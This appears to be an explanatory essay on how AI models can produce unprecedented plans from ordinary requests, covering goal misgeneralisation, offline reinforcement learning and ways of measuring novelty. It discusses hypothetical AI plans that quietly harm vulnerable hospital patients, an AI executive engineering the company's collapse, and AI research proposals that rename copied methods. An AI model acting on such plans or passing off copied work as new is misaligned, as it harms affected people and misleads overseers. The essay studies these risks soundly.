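# New plans and outputs from AI models given familiar inputs

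## The argument from familiar inputs and the objection from new outputs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text. People now ask them for business plans, mathematical proofs and whole pieces of software. Sometimes the request is ordinary but the answer is unlike anything a person has written. AI safety researchers care about these cases because developers use examples to teach models good behaviour, and it is hard to predict how a model will act in situations the examples don't cover. Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary request with an unprecedented answer is one of those situations.

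### How a model learns and writes

Developers build a model in stages, beginning with pretraining. This stage exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples from across the internet and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by over 100 independent experts. During pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make the real continuation a little more probable next time. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

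A user addresses the finished model through a prompt, which is simply the text that the model has to continue or answer. The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. So the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product:

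P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If each token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one half, that exact answer has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Almost any long answer is therefore a string of words that nobody has produced before, so novelty in this sense is easy to achieve. The model's own words also become part of its input. Halfway through a long plan, the model is continuing a text that it mostly wrote itself. Reasoning systems take this further by writing out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer.

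After pretraining, developers train the model further, and much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score can come from a reward model, a second model trained to imitate human judgements of answers. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a proof checker or a test suite, and is then called a verifiable reward. Pretraining pushes a model towards what people have written, while RL pushes it towards whatever scores well, even if nobody has written it before. Together, the two stages give the model dispositions to favour some actions and reject others. These dispositions can be called "learned values", a term that implies nothing about feelings.

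The distribution of a body of data is the range of cases in it and how often each occurs. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, defines distributional shift as a change in that distribution over time. For example, a shift occurs when a system trained to recognise road signs from summer photographs is used in snow. This is an input shift, which means that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it received in training. Output novelty, by contrast, is the degree to which a model's output differs from a stated body of earlier material, whatever the input. That material is the reference distribution, and it has to be stated because a proposal that is new to a town council can be familiar to economists.

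### The evolution analogy and Pope's critique

People who worry about input shift often draw an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes. In the ancestral environment, a taste for sugar, salt and fat led them to eat honey and cooked gazelle, which kept them alive. The modern environment contains ice cream, which fits those tastes better than any ancestral food did, and contraception, which separates sex from having children. Humans therefore behave differently now than they did in the environment that shaped them, and mostly do not pursue what selection rewarded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI is nearly certain to end humanity, uses the ice cream example to argue that an AI could likewise do well throughout its training and afterwards turn out to have goals other than the ones it was trained for.

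Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of such a catastrophe at around 5%, thinks this comparison pairs the wrong things. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) distinguishes the instructions that set up a learning process from the knowledge and habits learned through it. In humans, the genome contains the instructions, and the connections between brain cells store what is learned. In AI, the counterparts are the training code and the weights. Evolution acts on the genome and hardly at all on what an individual brain learns, whereas AI training adjusts the weights directly.

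Therefore, nobody trained ancestral humans and then deployed them in the modern world. Each person learns from scratch over a lifetime, so ancestral and modern people are, as Pope puts it, different "training runs" on different data. Two separately trained systems usually differ more than one system does between two settings, so treating the human case as one system changing settings makes people too pessimistic about AI. Pope adds that evolution could not have made ancestral humans care about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model is exposed to human ideas about right and wrong throughout its training. People come to want more ice cream because their brains reward them for eating it. The lesson for developers would be to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. Pope grants that this may be hard, because developers often do not know exactly what a learned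 reward function rewards.

The same critique covers the sudden leap in human abilities. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of it, culture advanced some 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI development has no comparable body of lost learning to recover, so on this account the human leap gives no reason to expect a similar one in AI. In a later comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Pope said the critique was aimed both at using the human leap as evidence for an AI leap and at trying to rescue evolution as an informative analogy for other parts of AI development.

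A more recent post, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), makes the point differently, arguing that broad analogies may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but that researchers can now look directly at how trained systems behave on unfamiliar inputs. That seems right, but rejecting the evolution analogy removes only one reason for pessimism. Models could still go wrong in new situations for reasons unrelated to evolution, and an optimist needs some positive reason to think they won't.

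### The argument from broad coverage

The argument from familiar inputs usually rests on the breadth of the training text, which covers medicine, law, office politics, moral philosophy and family quarrels. Almost anything a user types will resemble something in it. So if a model behaves well on familiar requests, the argument goes, it will behave well on nearly all requests.

Pope's essay provides some of the material for this argument but doesn't make all of it. Pope mentions the "enormous variety of content from the internet" to support a narrower point, that the odds of any given batch of new training data wrecking a model's good behaviour cannot be high, or present techniques would already be failing. The rule of thumb just before that remark is more useful here: training a model to perform action X in circumstance Y mainly makes it more likely to perform actions like X in circumstances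 like Y. If the training data covers enough circumstances, most new ones will resemble one the model was trained on.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that pretraining on human writing requires a model to grasp what people mean by helpfulness or honesty early in its development, which makes those concepts more likely to end up structuring its motivations. A model could still understand honesty without being honest. But Carlsmith also finds the record of existing models fairly encouraging, because good behaviour has carried over fairly well to inputs at least somewhat outside the training distribution, even though developers have used quite basic methods. That judgement is about ordinary use so far, and Carlsmith still considers it an open problem to ensure that good behaviour carries over on the first occasion when a failure would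 be dangerous.

The argument so far concerns only a model's inputs. To conclude that the model will behave safely, the argument's defenders must also assume that familiar inputs lead to familiar actions, and they seldom state this assumption.

### A hospital asks for a plan

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 people waiting for planned operations. A manager gives a model the waiting list, the operating theatre timetable and the staff rota, and asks for a plan to shorten the list. The request is very ordinary. Health services have published reports on this problem for decades, and the model's training text will contain many of them.

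The model replies with a plan that nobody has written before. Every evening the hospital forecasts which of the next fortnight's patients will probably cancel. It double-books their slots with patients who have agreed to come in at a day's notice in return for moving up the list. The likely cancellers get a later date, with physiotherapy in the meantime. Two neighbouring hospitals lend surgeons on days when everybody turns up.

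Each step in the plan has a precedent. Airlines overbook flights, clinics keep standby lists, and hospitals prescribe physiotherapy and share staff. But the combination is new, and it has an effect that no single step has. The people most likely to cancel may well be those with insecure jobs, no car, or a relative to look after, so the plan might work partly by sending them to the back of the queue. It might also shorten the list because some of them give up and leave it.

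The manager's request left room for this because it specified a result and not the steps, as people's requests generally do when they don't know how to get the result themselves. Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, distinguish tasks defined by their steps from tasks defined by their result. For example, a recipe gives the steps for making a cake, while the request "bake a cake" leaves them to the baker.

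Gillen and Barnett then state the objection in general form. An AI that takes on a new problem considers courses of action very unlike any that its training selected for or against. The training data do not settle how the AI's goals apply to these, so everything depends on how the goals generalise. They grant that more training on more varied data helps, but argue that some dependence on generalisation always remains because hard tasks are new by nature. Their argument does not separate input shift from output novelty, because it concerns projects on the scale of curing cancer, where the AI also learns new facts along the way. The hospital case does separate them. It is also much smaller, and its plan consists entirely of familiar steps, so it does not justify the same level of alarm.

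One of their thought experiments shows how an AI's action can change when its input does not. A chess program in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, uses training to identify promising moves and a search to examine what might follow. Its makers have also trained it to keep its bishops as far apart as possible. With a short search, it keeps them apart. With a longer search, it finds that it can win by bringing them together, and the search overrides the trained habit. The position on the board need not be unusual. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the same pattern under the label "More possibilities, more problems". An AI picks well from a narrow range of options, then becomes smarter or gains resources and picks something worse from a wider range, although its way of deciding has not changed.

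It is unclear whether Pope's rule of thumb can answer this objection, because it is about actions *like* X in circumstances *like* Y. The manager's request clearly resembles many familiar circumstances, but whether the plan resembles a familiar action depends on whether one looks at the steps or at the whole, and Pope's rule doesn't cover which comparison to use. Pope also discussed Yudkowsky's question of how anyone could get an AI to duplicate a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. He answered that models are far easier to align with goals for which there are many examples of people pursuing them, and that there are roughly zero examples of people duplicating strawberries. He thought it would be better to train an AI on broad aims such as following instructions, and then to approach the strawberry through many steps of research under human supervision. This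 is fairly reassuring for the hospital, since the training text is full of people treating patients decently. It is less reassuring if the manager reads a summary, likes the numbers and approves the whole plan at once.

If the model also runs the plan, its new outputs can lead to unfamiliar inputs. A chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents, which are models with tools and software that let them act with little human help. An agent in charge of the new booking system would soon receive data from a hospital that works like no hospital in its training text. The argument from broad coverage then fails, because it relies on the inputs being familiar.

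### What one would need to know about the plan

The plan's wording is new, but so is the wording of a holiday itinerary that a model assembles from what it has learned about trains and restaurants. Judging how new the plan is beyond its wording requires a reference distribution, such as all published plans or everything the base model would be at all likely to write, and a measure of distance from it. A plan that is very unlikely under the chosen reference is off-distribution relative to it, even when the request was not.

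Starting from human text limits how novel a model's outputs can be. Pope expects that AIs will find it hard to extend their competence to a new domain without gathering new data from it, much as scientific theory stalls without experiments. RL encourages novelty because it rewards any route to a high score. How far a model can move beyond human text depends on the balance between these influences, which developers partly control.

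How unusual a plan is doesn't determine whether the model's values apply to it. A model with a firm disposition to treat patients fairly might notice who ends up at the back of the queue, while one that only learned to avoid familiar kinds of unfairness might not. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, expects abilities to outpace alignment in such situations. Byrnes (2025), in *Sharp left turn discourse*, traces the disagreement to whether an AI's motivation to be obedient or helpful can survive repeated changes in its ideas and "available options".

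New plans can also be hard for people to judge. Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes an AI chief executive trained to raise the share price. The AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hand out prototypes at the shareholder meeting. As the AI planned, the government bans the bears, the company closes, and the shareholders are left with rare and extremely useful companions. The share price is now zero, so it no longer measures whether the shareholders gained. Most people also have no settled view on the morality of such bears, because the case lies outside their moral experience as well as the AI's training. Armstrong thinks people can usually extend their values to cases like this without disaster, but that their verdict may depend on which analogy they think of first. For example, a manager who compares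 the hospital's plan to airline overbooking would probably approve it, but one who has just spoken to a patient with no car might not.

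## When an action is off-distribution although its input is not

The manager's request is an input x, and the model's plan is an output y. Each input x occurs with frequency p(x), and, as before, p(y | x) is the probability of output y given that input. A trained model supplies p(y | x), which researchers call a policy, meaning the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

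Input shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs. It happens, for example, if a hospital starts sending the model photographs of handwritten waiting lists. The distribution of outputs for a given input, p(y | x), can change while p(x) stays the same. For example, after further training, the model may answer the same requests with overbooking schemes instead of extra evening clinics. The value of an output, r(x, y), can also change while both distributions stay the same. If parliament bans hospitals from double-booking operations, managers may send the same requests and get the same plans, but some plans that used to be good are now bad because they break the law.

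Safety researchers often use "distribution shift" to mean a shift in inputs. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, attributes many AI failures to changes in a system's environment, and gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and later finds a vase there. The robot's training data leave open whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Suppose instead that the vase was there throughout training, and the robot always happened to reach round it. If the robot then works out that reaching straight through is quicker, its camera still shows a familiar scene, but the data still leave open whether breaking the vase is acceptable. Monitoring for unusual inputs would not detect this problem.

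### Off which distribution?

A model's own answer is nearly always typical of that model. The surprise of an answer y to an input x, measured in bits, is −log₂ P(y | x). The earlier 1,000-token answer, with a probability of one half per token, scores 1,000 bits, which is normal if the model's answers of that length usually score about 1,000. An answer is off-distribution only if it is much less probable than the reference distribution's usual output.

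Suppose the same tokens have an average surprisal of 4 bits each under the base model, or 4,000 bits in all, while the base model's own answers of that length usually total about 1,500. The answer is then typical of the finished model but far off-distribution for the base model. The base model's total minus the finished model's total for the same answer, averaged over the finished model's answers, is the KL divergence in bits. RL can produce this gap without any change to the prompt, by making a once-rare kind of answer common.

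*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines out-of-distribution relative to each stage of training. An input is out-of-distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. For example, a coding instruction in an unusual format may be familiar from pretraining but not from the later stage in which a model learns from instructions paired with good responses. If the model then fails, the cause is difficulty following the instruction rather than a lack of knowledge.

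Their definition concerns inputs, but it also applies to outputs. The hospital plan might be improbable under human text as a whole, somewhat less improbable under the base model, and absent from the examples that developers used to train the model's values. The last of these probably matters most for safety, but it is hard to check. Developers can compute the base model's probability for any plan, but outsiders usually can't search the training data because, as Plaut notes, most companies don't release it. Wang and colleagues describe pretraining data as often only partly observable, or not observable at all. Outsiders who call an output "off-distribution" are therefore often making an educated guess.

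The model's own confidence is a weak substitute. Plaut wants agents to notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help, and reports tests of this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to collect a coin that always sits at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the wall. Some elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Asking for help whenever the agent's most probable action had a low probability was one of the two best methods, but it was only moderately successful. Even that method would miss the hospital plan if RL had made the plan highly probable.

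### Familiar states and untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning provides an exact version of the problem, because a program learns from a fixed log of past decisions and cannot try anything out. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of medical treatment. The log holds patients' symptoms and test results, along with what their doctors did, and nobody would let a half-trained program experiment on patients. A situation is called a state, s, and a choice is called an action, a. These correspond to x and y.

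Many such programs learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Each log entry contains a state, an action, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. In the common method called Q-learning, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The next state s′ is in the log, because the logged action led there. But the maximum runs over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took. The program must put a value on those too, with no record of what followed them.

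Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training the Q-function involves a shift in actions but not in states. They add that the policy may still reach unfamiliar states when deployed.

As the tutorial points out, a policy can only outperform the behaviour in its data by doing something different, so it can't avoid untried actions altogether. Offline RL therefore involves answering "what if" questions, which can sometimes be done well. For example, the tutorial suggests that a robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers could probably learn to make one with onions and carrots.

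Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that this can also fail badly. A program can assign unrealistic values to combinations of state and action missing from its data, which they call "extrapolation error". Missing data is the most obvious cause, but they name two others. A small log can misrepresent what usually follows an action, and training can put too much weight on common log entries and too little on the actions that the new policy selects.

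Their experiments used a simulated hopping robot. In one, two agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, but only one controlled the robot and gathered that data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, the learner received a million steps of an expert's behaviour and only had to copy it. It soon began to choose actions the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that standard algorithms trained on recordings of one policy playing Atari video games also did worse than that policy.

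These are small simulated tasks, and Fujimoto and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the paired agents to differences in the states their initial policies would visit, so the experiments do not perfectly isolate the effect of new actions. The failure on expert data is still hard to explain this way, since a program that ignored values and imitated the expert would have done fine.

### Choosing the best of a hundred estimates

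Extrapolation can underestimate the value of new actions as often as it overestimates it. Choosing the action with the highest estimate is still a problem, because it tends to select actions whose value has been overestimated.

Suppose an agent in a familiar state can take one familiar action, which it correctly values at 0.5, or any of 100 untried actions. The untried actions are all worth 0, but the agent's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

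The highest of 100 such estimates averages about 2.51, according to Gwern's table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws as 5.015, half of which is also about 2.51. The chance that every estimate falls below 0.5 is about 0.69¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁶. So the agent practically always passes over an action worth 0.5 for a worthless one that it values at about 2.5. With only one untried action, it would make this mistake about 31% of the time.

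James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. When all the options are equally good, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three options and 1.54 with ten, according to their figures as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). If the estimates are unbiased, the winning estimate is on average either exactly right or too high. This is because the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error for the truly best option, which averages zero. Arbital's warning that a wider range of options can lead to worse choices thus has a purely statistical version, which doesn't require bad values.

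The example is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the estimates have independent errors and that every new action is worthless. If one shared error moved all 100 estimates up or down together, the agent would choose wrongly 31% of the time instead of almost always. If the errors stayed independent but the new actions' true values varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest estimate would average about 2.8, while the action it belonged to would be worth about 0.56 on average. The agent would still be far too optimistic, but its choice would be slightly better on average than the familiar action.

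Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior belief about how good the options are likely to be. In the version with varying values, this means multiplying every estimate for a new action by 0.2. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. This is a serious difficulty for actions with no precedent, since priors normally come from past cases.

### The price of caution

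A cruder remedy is to lower the estimated value of every untried action. If the agent in the example subtracts 3 from each of these estimates, the chance that it picks a worthless action falls to about 2%. But the agent also rarely discovers better actions. If one untried action is truly worth 2, four times as much as the familiar one, its estimate before the subtraction would have to reach 3.5 for the agent to choose it, which happens only about 7% of the time.

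Fujimoto and colleagues instead limit which actions the value function can choose from. A second network proposes actions resembling those in the log for the current state, and the value function chooses among close variations on them. The researchers prove that, in small environments without chance events, a simple version of the method does at least as well as the policy that gathered the data, starting from any state in the log.

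Kumar and colleagues leave the menu open and change the estimates. Their conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

α × (average Q for actions the policy favours − average Q for actions in the log)

Both averages are over states in the log, because training never looks up a value at any other state. Minimising the penalty pushes down values that the data do not support, and α sets how strongly. With α large enough, the policy's estimated value is provably no higher than its true value, with high probability. The proof assumes, for simplicity, that every action has some chance of appearing in the log at every state. The guarantee is therefore weakest for truly unprecedented actions, although the method was designed for unseen actions.

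Conservative Q-learning (CQL) worked well in its developers' tests, where random behaviour scores about 0 and expert behaviour about 100. On recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot, a standard RL algorithm scored −1.9, plain copying 107.0 and CQL 104.8. When the recordings mixed expert with random behaviour, copying scored 1.3 and CQL 92.5. So CQL's caution about untried actions did not make it simply imitate everything in its data.

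Conservative methods can still be too pessimistic in their value estimates. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aim to be less pessimistic than earlier methods by estimating values from longer stretches of logged behaviour, which keeps the estimates closer to those of the policy that produced the log. They report that their method does at least as well as that policy and has guarantees of near-optimal performance.

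### From logged data to language models

This problem applies less to a base language model, which has no value function and doesn't search for the highest-valued answer. It samples text in proportion to its probability, so overestimated answers have no special advantage. Selection comes in later, for example when developers train against an imperfect reward model, or when software generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The errors in those scores are unlikely to be independent, because similar answers probably share them.

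Much RL for language models also lets the model try things. If the model overrates a new kind of proof step, the proof checker rejects the proof and training makes that step less likely. Fujimoto and colleagues note that optimism about the unknown can help an agent that is free to experiment, because it leads the agent to collect the missing data. But nobody can run the hospital plan 10,000 times before choosing it. When a model proposes something that nobody has tried and a manager approves it without testing it, the situation is closer to offline RL.

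In an online discussion, Martin Randall asks why anyone should think that a model's responses are further off-distribution than its prompts. Randall's prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5 are already unusual, since most training text isn't prompts for chatbots and a request for a rap battle between two fictional worlds is an unlikely sentence. One possible answer is that people learn by trial and error which prompts work, and those tend to be closer to the training data. But prompts also have to serve a human purpose, such as getting something funny, whereas responses are "optimized only to be in distribution". Randall suggests that once a model is reliable enough, its error rate should go down as the text gets longer.

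For a base model, this seems right. The user can make the prompt as strange as they like, while the model samples each continuation according to its probability. After RL, probability is no longer the only criterion, because training also optimises responses for their score. Randall's question is therefore a good reason not to assume that responses are always stranger than their prompts, but it doesn't rule out that some are.

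Seth Herd, who spent about two decades in a lab that built neural network models of the brain, thinks that dividing cases into in-distribution and out-of-distribution is too coarse. Herd compares the training data to an island. If a network has learned to recognise forks with three and five prongs, a four-pronged fork is like a lake, a gap surrounded by training data. A six-pronged fork is like a bay, because it is familiar in all respects but one. A two-pronged wooden fork seen from underneath a glass table is out at sea. How far a case lies from the data, and in which direction, matters more than whether it is technically outside.

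One reader replied that this makes sense for forks but is hard to apply to text, because sequences of words have no natural order along which to measure distance. Measuring how improbable a text is under a model seemed circular to this reader, because the model's own probabilities would then define which texts count as unfamiliar to it. Another pointed out that models represent text in thousands of dimensions, where a small step in a random direction almost always leaves the familiar region, so a two-dimensional picture is misleading. Herd conceded that nobody really knows which dimensions matter. They probably include abstract ones such as honesty, but training might instead pick out a narrower distinction, such as honesty when someone can tell.

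The charge of circularity is weaker when one model scores another's output. A base model gives the hospital plan a tiny probability, which reflects how training has changed the later model. But that probability doesn't show whether the plan is unusual in its wording, its method or its effect on patients, and only some of those differences affect whether the later model's values cover it.

Because each output becomes part of the next input, mistakes can also build up. The offline RL tutorial illustrates this with a policy that learns to copy correct actions and errs with probability ε in states like those in its data. One early mistake may take it to an unfamiliar state, where it keeps making mistakes. Ignoring a constant factor, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps is H²ε. If it had trained on the states it reaches itself, the bound would be Hε. With an error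 rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, these bounds are 10 and 0.1 mistakes.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has made a related argument against language models. If each token has an independent probability e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of T tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ᵀ. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but points out that it doesn't describe real systems if they can recover from errors. For example, the formula doesn't fit a reasoning model that makes a mistake in line 4 and corrects it in line 9. In the discussion of *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, one commenter adds that text can be off-distribution and still be coherent and true. Another says that without examples of correct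 outputs in some region, one shouldn't expect correct outputs there. Both can be right, because the second commenter's view is a sensible starting assumption that can still turn out wrong.

We can clearly distinguish a familiar input from a new output only for a single step. When a model answers a manager's familiar request with an unprecedented plan, only the output is new if we treat the request as x and the whole plan as y. But if we treat each token as a separate y, most of the steps also involve input shift, because each x includes the unprecedented plan so far.

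## Measuring how new a model's output is

Researchers use separate measures for the novelty of an output's wording, method and central idea. Each measure compares the output with its own reference distribution, such as a training corpus, the published literature or a library of formal proofs, so the measures often give different results for the same output.

### Matching words

The simplest approach is to search the training text for the output's word sequences. The usual measure of n-gram novelty is the share of an output's n-grams (runs of n words) that don't appear in the training text. The result depends heavily on n, since the training text usually contains nearly every two-word run in an output but few of its thirty-word runs.

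Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, use a version that avoids fixing n. For each word, software finds the longest run of words leading up to it that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and then calculates how often that run continues with that word:

P(word | preceding words) = count(run followed by word) / count(run)

If a run of words occurs 1,000 times and a particular word follows it 10 times, that word's probability is 1%. An expression's novelty score is its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of its words' probabilities. The corpora were the training text of two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, and held 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens.

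The researchers then had 26 professional writers read short passages of fiction, half from the *New Yorker* and half by AI. An expression counted as creative if it made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed original. A rise of one standard deviation in the novelty score roughly doubled the odds that an expression counted as creative. But the writers rated the most novel quarter of expressions "not creative" about 91% of the time. One such expression, by OpenAI's GPT-5, had someone saying blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty scores, including the plain sentence "Even when you're here, you're not here".

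The writers found only about 7% of all the expressions original, so the 91% figure is less bad than it sounds. More worryingly, the more novel expressions in the open models' writing were less likely to make sense in context, so unusual wording from these models was partly a sign of error. Human writing showed no such pattern.

### Matching meanings

Word matching also counts a paraphrase as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compare meanings. An embedding function φ turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The novelty of an output y is its distance from the nearest document d in the training corpus:

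novelty(y) = minimum over d of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

The software retrieves the 100 closest passages, cuts the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, and finds the best match for each piece. It then divides the similarity score by the typical score of human writing that the model never trained on. A result of 1 means the output is about as close to the training text as new human writing. A higher result means the output is more familiar.

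Researchers tested small open models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM models scored about 1 when they continued a human document, but stayed closer to their training text when they had no document to continue. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems were also relatively familiar, presumably because there are a limited number of ways to write them. Training the models to follow instructions made their answers less similar to the training text, although the researchers don't know which part of that training was responsible.

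Nonsense is also far from the training text, so Davydov and colleagues kept only correct answers when they compared performance on such tasks. Correctness is hard to judge, though. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a base model replied that it is harmless and scored 4.88, which is very familiar. The instruction-trained version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51, which is novel. Both answers were marked correct, but the reference answer was that the gum passes through. Some of the measured novelty here may therefore come from a misleading answer.

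### Asking experts

Whether a research idea is new depends on what researchers in the field have already tried, so they are well placed to judge it. In a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 49 researchers each wrote a proposal for a study of language models, and a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model put all the proposals into a uniform style, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing whether a person or the AI had written each one. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

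The AI had an advantage because it generated 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Most of the human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it near the middle of their own past ideas (top 43%). The ratings were also noisy. When half of the reviewers chose the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

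In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results as short papers, which new reviewers rated blind. The average novelty score fell from 5.78 to 4.73 for the AI's ideas and from 4.91 to 4.90 for the human ideas. The remaining difference between AI and human ideas could easily be due to chance.

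This result is odd if the scores measure distance from the literature, because the researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and both sets of ideas had aged by about the same amount. The most likely explanation is that the first reviewers were partly rating how novel the AI's proposals sounded.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found more direct evidence of this. They asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents had copied from earlier work, and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents, most of them generated with the code from the 2024 study. In 12 of them (24%), the experts found that the method matched an existing one point by point or borrowed heavily from two or three papers without credit, and the source papers' authors confirmed it. Including cases in which those authors could not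 be reached raises the figure to 36%.

One of the copies was a showcase example from the 2024 study. Its "resonance graph" was a published method's "weighted adjacency matrix" under a new name. Reviewers judging novelty had missed this, and so had the system's own plagiarism check.

The experts had been told to expect copying, and in four cases the source papers' authors lowered the similarity scores by two points or more. The study also did not test human proposals for comparison, and some of those would presumably have failed too. Still, the confirmed cases show that raters in a blind review can mistake a renamed method for a new one.

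Software did no better at finding sources. Gupta and Pruthi had a model write disguised copies of 480 papers. Two language models recognised about 89% of the pairs when given a copy and its source side by side, but found 51% and 69% of the sources when they had to search the literature. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies that the researchers gave it. So the hard part is finding the earlier work, which is also a problem for a human reviewer who has never read the source.

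Rating ideas one at a time can also hide repetition, because a model's ideas could each be rated well and still cover a narrow range. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) addresses this by comparing the whole distribution of AI ideas with the distribution of ideas in human papers.

### Comparing proofs with a formal library

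Mathematics allows a more exact comparison. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and Mathlib is its main library of checked results. Porto (2026) points out in *Beyond Correctness* that being absent from Mathlib isn't enough to make a theorem new. It may be a trivial statement that nobody has bothered to record, or a published theorem that nobody has translated into Lean.

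Comparing the library results that two proofs use is also unreliable. In Porto's tests, two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational shared only 5 of 18 results, which fits people's judgement that the proofs are different. But Euclid's and Euler's very different proofs that there are infinitely many primes appeared almost identical by this measure, because both Lean versions cited the same library theorem.

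*Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026) combines two tests and applies them to a proof found by Anthropic's Claude. The proof concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a certain line. Claude proved that at least two thirds of them lie on it and are simple, meaning that they don't coincide with one another. The previous record was five twelfths.

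Alpöge and Furman (2026), who checked the proof, explain in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* that it repairs a 1973 argument that had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. The proof replaces that assumption with the rank–trace inequality, which is about matrices, and takes its analytic estimates from earlier mathematicians. By this account, the proof is largely old material connected in a new way.

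The Lean version has 2,399 steps. For each one, Das and Banerjee first estimate how easily a prover could rebuild it from Mathlib and the earlier steps, using at most 50 moves and a shortlist of 500 library results. They call this ablation recoverability:

α₁ = 1 − (length of the rebuilt proof ÷ size of the original step)

The lowest possible score is 1/501, or about 0.002, and a step also gets this score if the rebuilding fails. The rank–trace inequality has a size of 150 and takes 13 moves to rebuild, so its score is 1 − 13/150 = 0.913. Its ingredients are readily available in the library.

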